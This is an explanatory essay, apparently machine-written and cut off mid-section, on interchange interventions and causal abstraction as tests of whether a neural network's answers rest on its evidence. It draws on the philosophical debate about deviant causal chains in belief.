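# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as a test for non-deviant reasoning in neural networks

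## When evidence causes a belief without being its basis

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed description of a system and a shorter description of the same system. The detailed description might be an artificial neural network with millions of internal numbers, and the shorter one a reasoning procedure with a handful of named steps. The relation holds when a change to a step of the procedure and the matching change inside the network have matching effects. Researchers test for it with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace some of its internal numbers with the ones it produces on another input, and check whether the output changes as the procedure predicts. If it does, that is evidence that the network carries out the procedure. It is harder to say whether it is also evidence that the network reaches its answers in the right way. Philosophers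 have long faced the same difficulty with human belief, because good evidence can cause a person to believe something without being the basis of the belief.

### Having reasons and using them

In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri imagines a juror who follows a trial closely and has excellent reasons to think the defendant guilty. She disregards them and believes he is guilty because a quarter came up heads. He is in fact guilty, so her belief is true, but it isn't based on the reasons she has that support it.

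Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, describe her situation with a distinction that Roderick Firth introduced in 1978. The juror has propositional justification, which means that she has sufficient reasons to believe the defendant guilty, and she would have it even if she never formed the belief. She lacks doxastic justification, which only a belief that someone actually holds can have. Silva and Oliveira set out the common picture in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, on which a person's belief is doxastically justified when she has sufficient reasons for it, she holds it, and it is appropriately connected to those reasons.

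Most epistemologists take that connection to be the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. These reasons need not be beliefs. A pain can be the basis of the belief that one is in pain, and a glimpse of a friend can be the basis of the belief that the friend is in the library.

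A belief can be based on good evidence and still be unjustified. Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* describes two men who know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. From these two premises alone, each concludes that the Spurs will win. Mr. Ponens uses modus ponens (if p then q; p; so q), while Mr. Lacy uses a rule on which any two premises yield any conclusion. Lacy's belief is unjustified, even though he has the same evidence as Ponens and bases the same conclusion on it. A neural network could fail in the same way, by taking in the right evidence but combining it in a way unrelated to what the evidence supports.

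### Why most accounts make basing causal

*Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz, 1997) already called the causal analysis the standard view. The main argument for it is that people usually have more reasons than they use, so something has to single out the ones they act on. In an example from Blake-Turner's *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, someone has several good reasons to take an umbrella: it is raining, the umbrella suits the outfit, and it makes a decent walking stick. The person takes it for the sake of the outfit. The obvious candidate for what distinguishes that reason is that it alone moved the person to act.

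Turri reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, which starts from the premise that reasons make a difference. Someone who learns that the eyewitness testimony had no effect on whether a juror believes in the defendant's guilt, or on how strongly, will conclude that the testimony was not her reason. Something must also explain why one available reason makes this difference and another does not. Causation explains this, since causes are difference-makers. The argument depends on finding fault with the existing non-causal theories, and Turri grants that someone may yet come up with a better one.

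On one of those theories, to base a belief on a reason is to judge that the reason is good evidence for it. Turri's counterexample is an exhausted job-seeker who judges two separate facts to be good evidence for life elsewhere in the universe but believes in it because of only one of them. That seems possible, if a little irrational. On another theory, which Bondy (2017) mentions in *Epistemic basing relation*, basing depends on what people would say in defence of their beliefs if asked. This would make basing easy to study in a chatbot, which will always give reasons on request, but the results would depend on reports that may be wrong.

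The best-known attack on the causal view is a case that Keith Lehrer published in 1971. A superstitious lawyer believes that a client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a long and correct line of reasoning to the same conclusion and accepts that it is correct, but it has no influence on the belief because the horror of the crimes makes everyone want the murderer found. Lehrer thinks the reasoning still gives the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, since only the card reading sustains the belief. Turri agrees with Goldman but admits to having no argument that would not assume the point at issue. The dispute matters here because an experiment that intervenes on causes can only find causal bases, so it would miss some genuine bases if Lehrer were right.

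### Sylvia and the spilled tea

Causing a belief is not enough to make a reason its basis, as the standard example, from Alvin Plantinga in 1993, shows. A man, whom Turri calls Al, suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. The belief rattles him. He drops his cup, the tea scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but nobody would say that he believes his leg hurts on the evidence that Sylvia is there. Philosophers use the term "deviant causal chain" for a sequence like this, in which a reason causes a belief in a way that does not make it the belief's basis.

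Al's belief about Sylvia causes his belief about his leg without being its basis. Each link in the chain is ordinary causation, and the first belief makes a difference to the last, since without Sylvia there would have been no spill. But seeing Sylvia causes the spill by startling Al, and a slammed door could have done the same. Whatever his belief about Sylvia might support as evidence plays no part in his arriving at the belief about his leg. The basis of that belief is the pain, and it is a good one. As Turri points out, though, a sound step from the pain to the belief does not mean that Al holds the belief because of a reason supplied by his belief about Sylvia.

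Sylvia's presence is no evidence about anybody's leg, but the same fault can occur when the evidence is good. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye describes someone who thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the conclusion "I am perspiring". These thoughts excite the person, the excitement causes sweating, and the person notices the sweat and believes "I am perspiring". The reason supports the belief, the person thinks it does, and it causes the belief, which is true. Yet the belief doesn't rest on the heat of the room. This kind of case is more worrying for anyone who judges a machine by its outputs, because neither the evidence nor the answer looks odd.

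The length of the chain doesn't explain the fault either. People reason soundly through many intermediate conclusions, and a chain with no intermediate thoughts can be deviant. In Turri's example, a malfunctioning bit of brain tissue makes Wilt go straight from believing that the lettuce has wilted to believing that the Patriots will win twelve games. Philosophers disagree about what the right kind of causation is. Some focus on how direct the cause is, and others on the habits or beliefs behind it.

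The same distinction applies to things without minds. Turri compares two cases of water boiling in a microwave oven. In the normal case, the microwaves heat the water until it boils. In the other, they set fire to a badly insulated wire. The fire disables the part that generates the microwaves, then spreads to the compartment and boils the water. Pressing start causes the water to boil in both cases, but the oven boils the water only in the first.

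One can ask about deviance in a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) without first deciding whether it believes anything. Whether language models have beliefs is an open question. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) investigates it by measuring how evidence shifts a model's confidence, while *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) allows models a kind of animal knowledge but no access to the reasons that make the knowledge well founded. The terms "answer", for what a model produces, and "basis", for the evidence the answer rests on, do not imply that the model has beliefs or that it lacks them.

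### From the spilled tea to a neural network

Suppose a language model reads a case file and must answer whether a suspect was in a certain building. The correct answer is yes if the door log and the badge record both show an entry, or if camera footage shows the suspect inside. In this file, the log and the badge record both show an entry, there is no camera footage, and the model answers yes. If we remove the log and the badge record, it answers no. The evidence is good, and it apparently caused the correct answer.

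All of this could be true of a model in which the evidence causes the answer without being its basis, as in the spilled tea example. The two records might make the file longer, and the model may have learned in training to answer yes to long files. An investigator could detect this by padding a file with irrelevant paragraphs, but only after thinking of the possibility, and there are many others.

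A model's explanations of its own reasoning are also unreliable evidence of what its answers are based on. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that language models' outputs systematically lack proper basing, citing the fact that models sometimes succeed at a task while explaining it wrongly, and sometimes diagnose a problem correctly but fail to fix it. The first pattern suggests that the stated explanation did not produce the success, but it provides much less evidence about what did. People can also reason well and describe their reasoning badly. Finding out how the evidence led to the answer requires examining the model's processing between the two.

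A neural network computes its output in layers. The input is a list of numbers, which in a language model represent pieces of text. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The resulting values are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as its input, and so on until the last layer produces the output. Training sets the weights, and the activations vary with the input and contain what the network has computed so far.

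Researchers use causal models to describe which activations matter for what. A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule that sets each variable's value from the values of its immediate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the height of the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether there is meat on the grill. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which overrides that variable's rule and leaves every other rule unchanged. If the gas is on high and someone sets the flame to low without changing the gas level or the igniter, the meat comes out rare but the gas stays on high, because an intervention affects only variables downstream of it.

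A network is already a causal model in this sense. Its variables are the inputs, activations and output, and its weights define the rules. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) begin by imagining a science of the brain in which researchers could record and alter any neural activity. Researchers can more or less do this with artificial networks, limited mainly by computing power.

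The same paper contains a network small enough to follow by hand. Its thirteen variables are four inputs, two layers of four units each, and one output. The inputs form two pairs, and a pair matches when its two inputs are equal. The task is to distinguish cases where both pairs match or neither does from cases where only one does. In the first layer, one unit subtracts the second input from the first and another subtracts the first from the second, with negative results set to zero. Both units are therefore zero exactly when the first pair matches. The other two units do the same for the second pair, and the rest of the network compares the results. A three-step procedure describes this more briefly: check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second pair matches, and see whether the two results agree.

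On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so the network answers no. On the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second differs, so it again answers no. We then run the first input again, but set the two units that compare the first pair to zero, the value both had on the second input. The network now answers yes, which it did for neither input on its own. The three-step procedure predicts this answer because the first check is now set to "match" and the second pair still matches, so the checks agree.

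Copying activations from one run into another in this way is an interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching. It works in the small network, as expected, because Geiger and colleagues chose the weights so that the network would follow the procedure. We can't assume that a trained language model follows a given procedure, and nobody has labelled its units.

Suppose a researcher finds activations in the case-file model that seem to encode whether the door log and the badge record both show an entry. She copies them from a run on a file with both records into a run on a file with neither, and the model's answer changes from no to yes. She repeats this with thousands of pairs of files, and the answer changes exactly when the reasoning procedure predicts it will. Has she shown that the evidence produced the model's answer in the right way?

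She has learned more than she could by deleting records. Her experiment intervenes on the middle of the causal chain, and well-chosen pairs of files would have revealed whether those activations tracked only the length of the file. But Al's accident also has a causal model, with variables for seeing Sylvia, being rattled, spilling the tea, feeling pain and believing that one's leg hurts. Interventions would come out as the model predicts. If someone steadied Al's hand, for example, he would not form the belief about his leg. The chain would still be deviant, even though the model was accurate. If the researcher's result shows more than the accuracy of a causal model, it must be because of which procedure the network matched, or because of something about the match that is missing from the tea example.

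## What the right kind of causing requires

Because of cases like Al's spilled tea, a causal theory of basing needs a further condition that ordinary reasoning meets and his accident does not. Philosophers have proposed conditions on the route from the reason to the belief, the believer's habits, the believer's own view of the evidence, and how the belief varies with what the evidence shows. The choice matters when testing a network, because swapping activations can provide good evidence that some of these conditions hold but very little evidence that others do.

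### McCain: nothing in between

Kevin McCain defines basing in terms of interventions, which researchers also perform on neural networks. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person's belief is based on her reasons if and only if each reason is both a direct cause and an actual cause of the belief, and she would keep the belief if someone set all its other direct causes to zero and left her reasons unchanged.

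The rule for the case file (both records, or the camera) shows how these conditions differ. A direct cause of the answer is anything that can change it while everything else is held fixed at some chosen values. The camera is a direct cause because, when the log shows no entry, the footage alone determines the answer. An actual cause has to make a difference in the case at hand. If both records show an entry and there is no footage, adding footage would leave the answer at yes, so the camera is not an actual cause of this yes. The log and the badge record are actual causes, since removing the entry from either one would change the answer to no. Together they are also sufficient, because they produce a yes without any footage.

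Al's belief about Sylvia fails the test of directness. If his leg already hurts, whether he thinks he sees Sylvia makes no difference to his belief that it hurts. The belief about Sylvia affects the belief about his leg only through the pain, and the pain is the basis of the belief about his leg. According to the encyclopedia's summary, described there as oversimplified, McCain solves the problem of deviant chains by not letting chains count as bases at all.

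But ordinary reasoning also has chains. Suppose Sally infers q from p and "if p then q", and then infers t from q and "if q then t". On McCain's account, her belief that t is not based on her belief that p. He accepts this, and says that her belief that t still depends on her belief that p. If the case-file model first works out whether both records show an entry and then uses the result, the log is a basis of that result and the result is a basis of the answer. This description seems to lose little, as long as an investigator checks both steps.

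A cause can also be direct and still look deviant. In *Believing for Reasons*, Jewell (2015) imagines Margo, who has an undetected brain lesion. Because of the lesion, her belief that her coffee is bitter directly causes and sustains a belief that Vincent Gallo loves shellfish. Jewell denies that the first belief is her reason for the second, but notes that McCain seems to accept such cases as basing. McCain's verdict is tolerable if we ask separately whether the basis supports the belief, since bitter coffee is no evidence about anyone's taste in food. That verdict would mean that strange wiring does not count against a network, provided that its outputs have the right causes.

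### Flowerree's objections

Flowerree argues in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation* that a belief can meet McCain's conditions and still be unjustified. In the example, lightning strikes a woman named Ann. The strike causes a lottery ticket to appear at her feet and causes her to believe that the ticket is there and that, if it is, the lottery is rigged in her favour. She concludes that the lottery is rigged. Her premises entail and cause this conclusion, but it is no better justified than they are.

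McCain answered in *A Theory of Evidence and Well-Founded Belief*, Syndicate's online symposium on his book. He said that an unjustified premise can't justify anything, so Ann has no good reason to begin with. If a belief rests on other beliefs, those must be well founded too, and the series can end in experiences, which don't rest on anything further. Flowerree objected that this explains well-founded belief by appeal to well-founded belief. McCain replied that it doesn't, because the core of his analysis mentions only causes.

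Whichever definition is right, an investigator has to find out what causes an intermediate result as well as what effect it has. Suppose that some of the model's activations encode "both records show an entry" and affect the answer exactly as they should. The answer is still badly founded if those activations respond to something else, such as the word "badge" appearing twice in the file.

Flowerree's other example is harder to deal with. Chet, an employer reviewing a hundred job applications, correctly concludes that Trayvon's file is poor. Trayvon has little experience and did not attend a prestigious school. But Chet has a racial bias he is unaware of, and he would have judged the same file differently under a typically white name. The evidence both supports and causes his belief. We can find the fault only by asking how he would have judged a file he never saw.

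McCain replied that the bias is among the causes of Chet's belief. If someone removed it and left the evidence alone, Chet would no longer think the file poor, so the evidence is not sufficient in the way the account requires. Flowerree doubts that the bias is a separate cause that anyone could remove. She argues that Chet has a single way of forming beliefs, which sometimes works badly. She adds that McCain's definition considers only what happens when either the evidence or everything else is set to zero, and that neither comparison reveals the fault in Chet's reasoning. McCain's second reply was that variables can have more than two values, and that we can change the name and keep the rest of the file as it is.

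This reply seems right, but it works only if someone thinks to vary the suspect's name. Like Chet, a model could treat the same two records as proof for some suspects and not for others. Swaps between files that differed only in the suspect's name would reveal this fault, but even thousands of swaps among files about one suspect would not.

Flowerree also argues that evidence never causes a belief directly. People have evidence for many things they never come to believe, so something must first make them consider the question. In her view, the answer then seems to them to be yes, and this seeming triggers a disposition to believe it. If we hold the seeming and the disposition fixed, changing the evidence does not change the belief, so on McCain's account no belief would be based on evidence. McCain replied that a seeming may itself be evidence. Flowerree answered that seemings would then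 leave no role for other evidence, because nothing else would ever be a direct cause. McCain responded that if "seeming" just means whatever triggers the disposition, an ordinary visual experience of a tree can be a seeming.

### Directness depends on the list of variables

The difficulty is worse in a neural network. Each layer takes its input from the one before, so fixing all the activations in one layer stops changes to the file from affecting the answer. If every activation counts as a variable, the only direct causes of the output are activations in the last layer before it, so no record in the file could be a basis for the answer, however well the network reasoned.

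A very short list causes the opposite problem. If it contains only the records, the camera footage and the answer, the records are direct causes. But by the same method, Al's belief about Sylvia is a direct cause of his belief about his leg if the list omits the pain. McCain (2015), in *Interventionism Defended*, follows the philosopher James Woodward in defining a direct cause relative to a set of variables. He also grants that any two causally related things plausibly have intermediate links between them, except perhaps in fundamental physics.

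In that paper McCain defends Woodward against Michael Strevens, who objects that such definitions make causation relative to a person's perspective. Woodward's answer concerns contributing causes, which may act through intermediate steps. He says something is a contributing cause without qualification if it is one relative to some set of variables, and adding more variables never takes that status away. Strevens disputes this and McCain upholds it. Even if McCain is right about contributing causes, adding variables can stop something from being a direct cause. The account gives the correct verdict only because adding the pain stops Al's belief about Sylvia from being a direct cause.

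Choosing the list therefore requires a principle. The introduction to the Syndicate symposium suggests one when it says that evidence causes a belief directly if it does so without a detour through mental states that are irrelevant as evidence. On that reading, the chain from the records to the answer can run through any number of layers, as long as it doesn't pass through something that is no reason for the answer. For example, "both records show an entry" is a reason to say yes, but the length of the file is not. This principle is looser than McCain's official definition, but an investigator can apply it to a network.

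### Turri: habits of thought

Turri distinguishes the right kind of causing by the believer's cognitive traits rather than by the causal route. On his account, R is among a person's reasons for a belief if and only if R's causing the belief manifests at least some of that person's cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or keeping beliefs in certain circumstances, such as taking experience at face value or reasoning by modus ponens. Al may well have a habit of believing that he is in pain when he is, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the causing as a whole, from Sylvia to the sore leg, manifests no such trait. Wilt's move from lettuce to football, which came from a random malfunction, does not manifest one either.

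Manifesting a disposition is different from behaving in line with it. Blake-Turner uses an example from Ernest Sosa, in which a fragile vase falls and shatters, but only because a demon zaps it at the moment of impact. The vase does what fragile vases do, but not because it is fragile. One worry about Turri's approach is that telling the two apart requires already understanding deviant causation, which the approach was meant to explain. A possible reply is that the distinction applies to far more than beliefs, so connecting basing to it is progress even if the distinction itself can't be analyzed further.

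Ye objects that a deviant route can be habitual. Joe always runs when he believes he is late for class, and whenever he runs, he believes he is running. He therefore has a stable disposition to go from "I'm late" to "I'm running", but being late isn't his reason for believing he is running. Turri could say that this disposition isn't cognitive, because it goes through Joe's legs. Ye thinks this would rule out too much, since normal inference also involves purely physical activity in the brain. But Ye seems to overlook that the activity in Joe's brain is how he thinks, whereas his running is just something he notices.

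Jewell gives an example in which the whole causal chain is within the mind. A woman has a compulsion to believe that people are her friends whenever she believes something bad about them. She denounces the compulsion but can't change it. Jewell directs the example at an older theory of David Armstrong's, but it works equally well against Turri's, because the compulsion is a stable disposition to form beliefs and is also a malfunction. Reserving the term "cognitive trait" for dispositions that normally yield knowledge would exclude the compulsion, but as Jewell points out, it would also make it impossible to believe something only for a bad reason, which people do all the time. Jewell's own view is that believing for a reason exercises a capacity whose function is sensitivity to good reasons. It is unclear what would give a network's parts that function, since training rewards correct answers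 however the network arrives at them.

In a network, a habit would be a route that operates across many different files, so one impressive swap can't establish it. But a model that says yes to every long file also has a habit, and the two records trigger it by adding to the length, much as being late triggers Joe's running. Blake-Turner describes a disposition that would separate the cases, which is treating something as a reason. Part of this disposition is being ready to drop a belief on learning that the reason for it is false or does not support it. If we add a sentence saying that someone stole the suspect's badge the day before, a model that was using the badge record as evidence should become less likely to say yes. A model that was responding to length will be at least as likely to say yes as before.

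### Ye: taking the evidence to support the answer

According to Ye, whether a causal chain is deviant depends on why it happens, which can't be determined from any feature of its route. A belief is based on a reason if and only if the reason causes the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. Al's belief about Sylvia is not the basis of his belief about his leg because he doesn't think that seeing her supports any conclusion about his leg.

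The "because" here is causal, so one thing causes another to have a certain effect. Ye explains this with Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. When someone clicks a mouse and the cursor moves, the click is the triggering cause. The engineers' work in building the computer is the structuring cause, as it explains why clicks move cursors. Similarly, evidence triggers a belief, and taking the evidence to support the belief explains why the evidence can trigger it. It would not be enough for the two to produce the belief side by side, since they do so for the excited person in the hot room, whose belief still doesn't rest on the heat.

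Ye adds that basing is proper when the belief about support is itself justified. That would explain what is wrong with Mr. Lacy, who is not justified in believing that any two premises support any conclusion. It also explains the effect of learning that one's reasoning may be impaired. A detective has concluded from the fingerprints and the witnesses that Jack is the murderer, and then learns that the coffee he drank contained a drug that impairs reasoning without the drinker noticing. The fingerprints support his conclusion as strongly as before, but he is no longer justified in believing that they do.

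The most common objection is that this makes basing too intellectual. Children form justified beliefs about the tables in front of them, but they don't seem to have opinions about evidential support. Ye answers that a child can have such an opinion without the concept of evidence, since "if this, then that" comes close enough, and without putting it into words or having it in mind at the time. Ye concedes that some two-year-olds may lack even this. But if a child's experience simply causes the belief that there is a tree, and the child registers no connection between experience and the world, Ye finds it hard to say how this differs from Joe's case. Jewell thinks that young children and unsophisticated adults plainly do believe things for reasons, and that a theory is worse if it can't allow for this.

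A second objection is that the belief about support would need a basis too, which would require another belief about support, and so on without end. Ye replies that the series stops at basic rules such as modus ponens, which people are justified in accepting without further reasons.

Jewell's lesions are a problem here too. John believes that Anna is rude and that her rudeness makes it likely that she is his friend. A lesion makes these two beliefs together cause him to believe that she is his friend, but he hasn't reasoned to that conclusion. Jewell wrote before Ye and leaves open exactly how the two beliefs combine. Still, if a lesion can make them jointly cause another belief, it is not obvious why one couldn't make the belief about support play the structuring role.

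A network's equivalent of taking the premises to support the conclusion depends on where the rule comes from. Suppose the model's instructions say that entries in both records prove that the suspect was there. Some of its activations will then carry that rule, and they may explain why the records lead the model to answer yes. An investigator could test this by replacing those activations with ones from a run with a different rule and checking whether the records lose their effect.

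If the model learned the rule in training, the structuring cause is its weights. Weights that produce a yes from these records amount to a disposition to give that answer on that evidence, and Ye argues that taking the evidence to support the answer is more than such a disposition. On Ye's account, then, the network might have to represent that the records support the answer, not just respond as if they did. Swapping the activations for "both records show an entry" can't show whether the network represents this.

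### Peacocke and Wedgwood: following the content

Another way to exclude Al's accident is to point out that the details of what he saw hardly mattered. Christopher Peacocke developed this kind of idea for intentional action in *Holistic Explanation* (1979) and called it differential explanation. In normal action, the particular features of what a person does are a function of the features of what they intended. Someone who means to reach for the cup on the left reaches left, and would have reached right if they had meant to reach for the cup on the right.

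For belief, this means the conclusion should vary with the content of the evidence. If seeing Sylvia's brother had startled Al just as much, he would have formed the same belief about his leg. The model that says yes to long files fails in the same way. If both records put the suspect in a different building, the file would be just as long and the model would still say yes. An investigator can check for this failure by comparing the model's answers on files whose records differ in details such as the date, the building or the name on the badge.

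Variation isn't enough for good reasoning, since the conclusions of someone who always believed the opposite of what the evidence supports would vary too. In *The normative force of reasoning*, Wedgwood (2006) proposes a stronger condition, that reasoning is a causal process in which certain normative facts have effects. Jewell explains that in the simplest kind of inference, mental states directly cause a belief precisely in virtue of making it rational. They do this when the causing manifests a general disposition to form the beliefs that one's mental states make rational, over a wide though not unlimited range. Seeing Sylvia does not make it rational to believe that one's leg hurts, so it cannot have caused Al's belief about his leg in this way.

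Wedgwood acknowledges that this leaves out everyone who reasons badly. That is a serious gap in a general theory of believing for reasons, but it hardly matters for testing whether a model reasons well.

In a further objection, Jewell imagines that a disease takes away Carlos's disposition to reason by modus ponens but leaves his other reasoning intact. A lucky lesion then gives him a new disposition to form exactly the beliefs that modus ponens would give him. Jewell thinks it intuitive that when Carlos uses this new disposition to conclude that today is a holiday, he does not believe it for a reason, even though he still seems to have the general disposition that Wedgwood describes. Wedgwood had considered a similar case and said that such a narrow disposition might be a non-rational compulsion, unconnected to any general ability to reason. Jewell responds that Wedgwood states his theory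 in terms of dispositions, not abilities.

Jewell may be wrong about Carlos. If the lesion works for every instance of modus ponens, we could equally say that it has repaired his reasoning. The question matters for neural networks because training, an outside process, installed all of their dispositions. If the lesion disqualifies Carlos because of where his disposition came from, training might disqualify every network, whatever its activations did. If the problem is instead that his disposition is isolated from the rest of his reasoning, we can ask whether a particular network's dispositions are isolated in the same way.

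Tests on one kind of case file are not enough to show that a model answers yes because the evidence supports a yes. The model might follow the rule "both records, or the camera" perfectly through machinery that does nothing else. An investigator would also want to find the same machinery at work on other evidence and other patterns of inference.

### From a passed swap to a basis

McCain's account gives the most direct argument from the researcher's experiment to a conclusion about basing. The list of variables can come from the reasoning procedure: the log, the badge record, the camera, whether both records show an entry (the intermediate result), and the answer. If she takes a file with both records and no footage, replaces the activations for the intermediate result with those from a file with neither record, and the answer changes from yes to no, then the intermediate result was an actual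 cause of the answer in the first file. It was also a direct cause relative to this list, because the log, badge record and camera stayed the same and no listed variable lies between the intermediate result and the answer.

Her original swap went the other way, turning a no into a yes. If neither file had footage, everything else on the list that could produce a yes was absent, as the sufficiency condition requires. Each step is a reason for the next, and each also meets McCain's conditions if swaps that target the log and the badge record separately show that the intermediate result depends on them as it should.

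The last point distinguishes this from Al's accident, which also has an accurate causal model. Being rattled made Al spill the tea, but being rattled is not evidence of having spilled tea. So a match between a network and a procedure is relevant to basing only if the procedure's earlier steps support its later ones. When they do, passing an interchange test comes close to satisfying McCain's account.

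An interchange intervention doesn't quite meet the sufficiency condition. The condition covers all the other direct causes, including those nobody thought to list, and the activations the researcher copied may carry more than the result she named. If they also carry the length of the original file, the swap changed two things at once.

Turri's account requires somewhat more. Thousands of successful swaps on varied files are good evidence of a stable disposition, but they don't show whether it is a disposition to treat the records as evidence. The same method could test for Peacocke's condition if the procedure included the details of the records and not only whether they show an entry. Ye's and Wedgwood's accounts require much more, because a network could produce all of these results without representing evidential support or being able to reason about anything but door logs.

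| Account | Condition on the causing | Kind of test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| McCain | The evidence is a direct and actual cause of the answer, and suffices with the other direct causes set to zero | Interchange interventions at each step, with other possible causes held fixed or switched off |
| Turri | The causing manifests a habit of forming answers in that way | Swaps across many varied files, and files that add information discrediting a record |
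| Ye | The evidence causes the answer because the model takes it to support that answer | Replacing the activations that carry the rule, to see whether the records lose their effect |
| Peacocke | The answer varies with the details of the evidence | Swaps between files whose records differ in date, building or person |
| Wedgwood | The evidence causes the answer in virtue of making it rational | Looking for the same machinery at work on other evidence and other patterns of inference |

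## Writing the reasoning hypothesis and its rivals

When a swap changes a network's answer, the researcher learns that the copied activations matter. Whether the change is evidence of good reasoning depends on what she takes the activations to represent and what else could have produced the change. So before she can use a swap as evidence about deviance, she needs to write causal models of both the reasoning she thinks the network carries out and the deviant processes that could be mistaken for it.

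*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the formal side of this test. The researcher writes a high-level algorithm, which is a small causal model with readable variables. She then chooses an alignment, which pairs each variable with a part of the network's activations. Unpaired activations go into a leftover group, about which the algorithm makes no predictions. The usual score is the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Because the score compares only outputs, what it shows about how the network reached its answer depends on which algorithm she wrote.

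### The building example as a causal model

The rule for the case file is easier to compare with its rivals if its five variables have short names. The door log is o1, the badge record is o2 and the camera is o3, and each is true if it puts the suspect inside. The intermediate result is o4, and the answer is o5:

o4 = o1 and o2

o5 = o4 or o3

The formula comes from *Bucketing the Good Apples* by Li, Tan and colleagues (2026). They trained GPT-2-small, an early twelve-layer language model, on a puzzle with this structure. o1 and o2 are each true when a given pair of symbols in a list differs, and o3 is true when another pair matches. The training data contained only inputs and correct answers, and the model got 99.7% of the test cases right.

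That accuracy doesn't show that the model computes o4. As Li and colleagues point out, another algorithm, (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3), gives the same answer on every input. In the building example, this algorithm checks whether the log or the camera puts the suspect inside, then whether the badge record or the camera does, and says yes if both checks succeed. Each step supports the next, so this reasoning isn't deviant. But if the model reasoned this way, it would not base its answer on "both records show an entry", because it would never work that out.

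A deviant algorithm can match the answers just as well. Suppose that a log or badge record fills one page if it shows an entry and no pages otherwise, and that a description of camera footage fills two pages. A model that says yes whenever the file has at least two pages is then right about all eight combinations of evidence, because both records together or footage alone fill two pages, while a single record fills only one. This rule describes the model that says yes to long files precisely enough to yield predictions.

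Swapping activations can distinguish the three algorithms, which ordinary files can't do. In the table, the base is the file the model is answering about, and the source is the file that supplies the copied activations. Each of the last three columns gives the answer after the swap under a different assumption about what the copied activations carry.

| Base | Source | "Both records show an entry" | "The log or the camera shows an entry" | Number of pages |
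|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Both records | Yes | No | Yes |
| Badge record only | Camera only | No | Yes | Yes |
| No evidence | Two pages of irrelevant text | No | No | Yes |
| Both records | Log only | No | Yes | No |

The first row is the swap that looked promising at first, but the page counter passes it too. The second row distinguishes the intended algorithm from both rivals. A researcher considering only the intended algorithm would have little reason to try this second swap, because o4 is false in both files and swapping it should change nothing.

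A subtler page counter handles the footage correctly, counts only the pages of the two records, and gives the intended answer in all four rows. The researcher can detect it only with a file in which a single record runs to two pages, and she is unlikely to make one unless she has thought of this rival.

She also has to choose how finely to divide each variable's values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues discuss the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that the crimson made it peck is misleading, because it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, o1 should be "the log shows an entry" rather than "the log shows an entry at 9:14", unless the time affects the answer, in which case the coarser variable would leave out something that matters.

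### Four forms of deviance

The philosophers' cases and the formal framework together suggest four ways a network could give the right answers without reasoning as the algorithm describes. This division is this report's proposal, not an established classification.

One possibility is that the evidence affects the answer through a wrong feature, one that doesn't support the answer. The page counter is an example, and so is Al, whose belief about Sylvia affected him by startling him. A rival hypothesis that includes the feature as a variable can expose the fault, provided that the feature doesn't track the evidence in every file.

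Another is an idle step, where the network works out the right intermediate result but doesn't use it. For example, its activations might encode "both records show an entry" while the answer comes from somewhere else. This is closer to Turri's juror, who has excellent reasons but decides by a coin flip, than to the spilled tea. The rival is a causal model in which o4 is present but o5 doesn't depend on it. On that model, replacing o4 alone should change nothing.

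A network might also have a partial route, meaning it reasons as described on some inputs and does something else on the rest. For example, Chet, the biased employer, may judge most applications properly. Li and colleagues found a harmless case in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. The model read ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as who filled a cup, with more than 98% accuracy. Swaps supported the hypothesis that it finds the relevant statement by its position in the list, but mainly when that statement was among the first three or the last. To expose a partial route, the rival hypothesis needs a switch that applies the intended algorithm to some inputs and another rule to the rest, and the test files must include both kinds of input.

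The remaining form is a hidden accident, in which the right variable gets the right value and has the right effects, but an irregular process below the level of description sets that value. In Turri's microwave example, a fire in the oven boils the water. If the only variables are whether someone pressed start and whether the water boiled, the burning oven looks the same as a working one.

Comparing a hypothesis with rivals at the same level of description cannot reveal a hidden accident, because an abstraction deliberately leaves out detail. For example, the three-step procedure for comparing pairs keeps whether two inputs differ but not which is larger, and it omits the small network's second layer. *Causal Abstraction* proves that every alignment amounts to three operations: removing variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. If an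 orderly process and an accident always give o4 the same value, with the same effects on the answer, these operations reduce them to the same causal model. They then make the same predictions, so no swap can distinguish them.

The researcher could model in more detail how the network gets from the words of the two records to o4. That might reveal the accident, but the new variables would have lower-level details of their own, which could contain another accident.

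This gap seems smaller in practice than in principle. A network applies the same weights on every run, so a one-off malfunction like Wilt's is unlikely. If an irregular process gives the right value only on the tested files, it will go wrong on others, and a rival with a wrong feature or a partial route can then expose it. An accidental process that gives the right value on every file is more like Carlos's lesion, which replaced his ability to use modus ponens with an exact copy, and it is debatable whether his beliefs are badly based.

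### An unused comparison that counts as a step

A researcher can test whether a step is idle by replacing it and seeing whether the answer changes, but the result can depend on how she describes the system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows this with two circuits that do the same pairs task as the small network.

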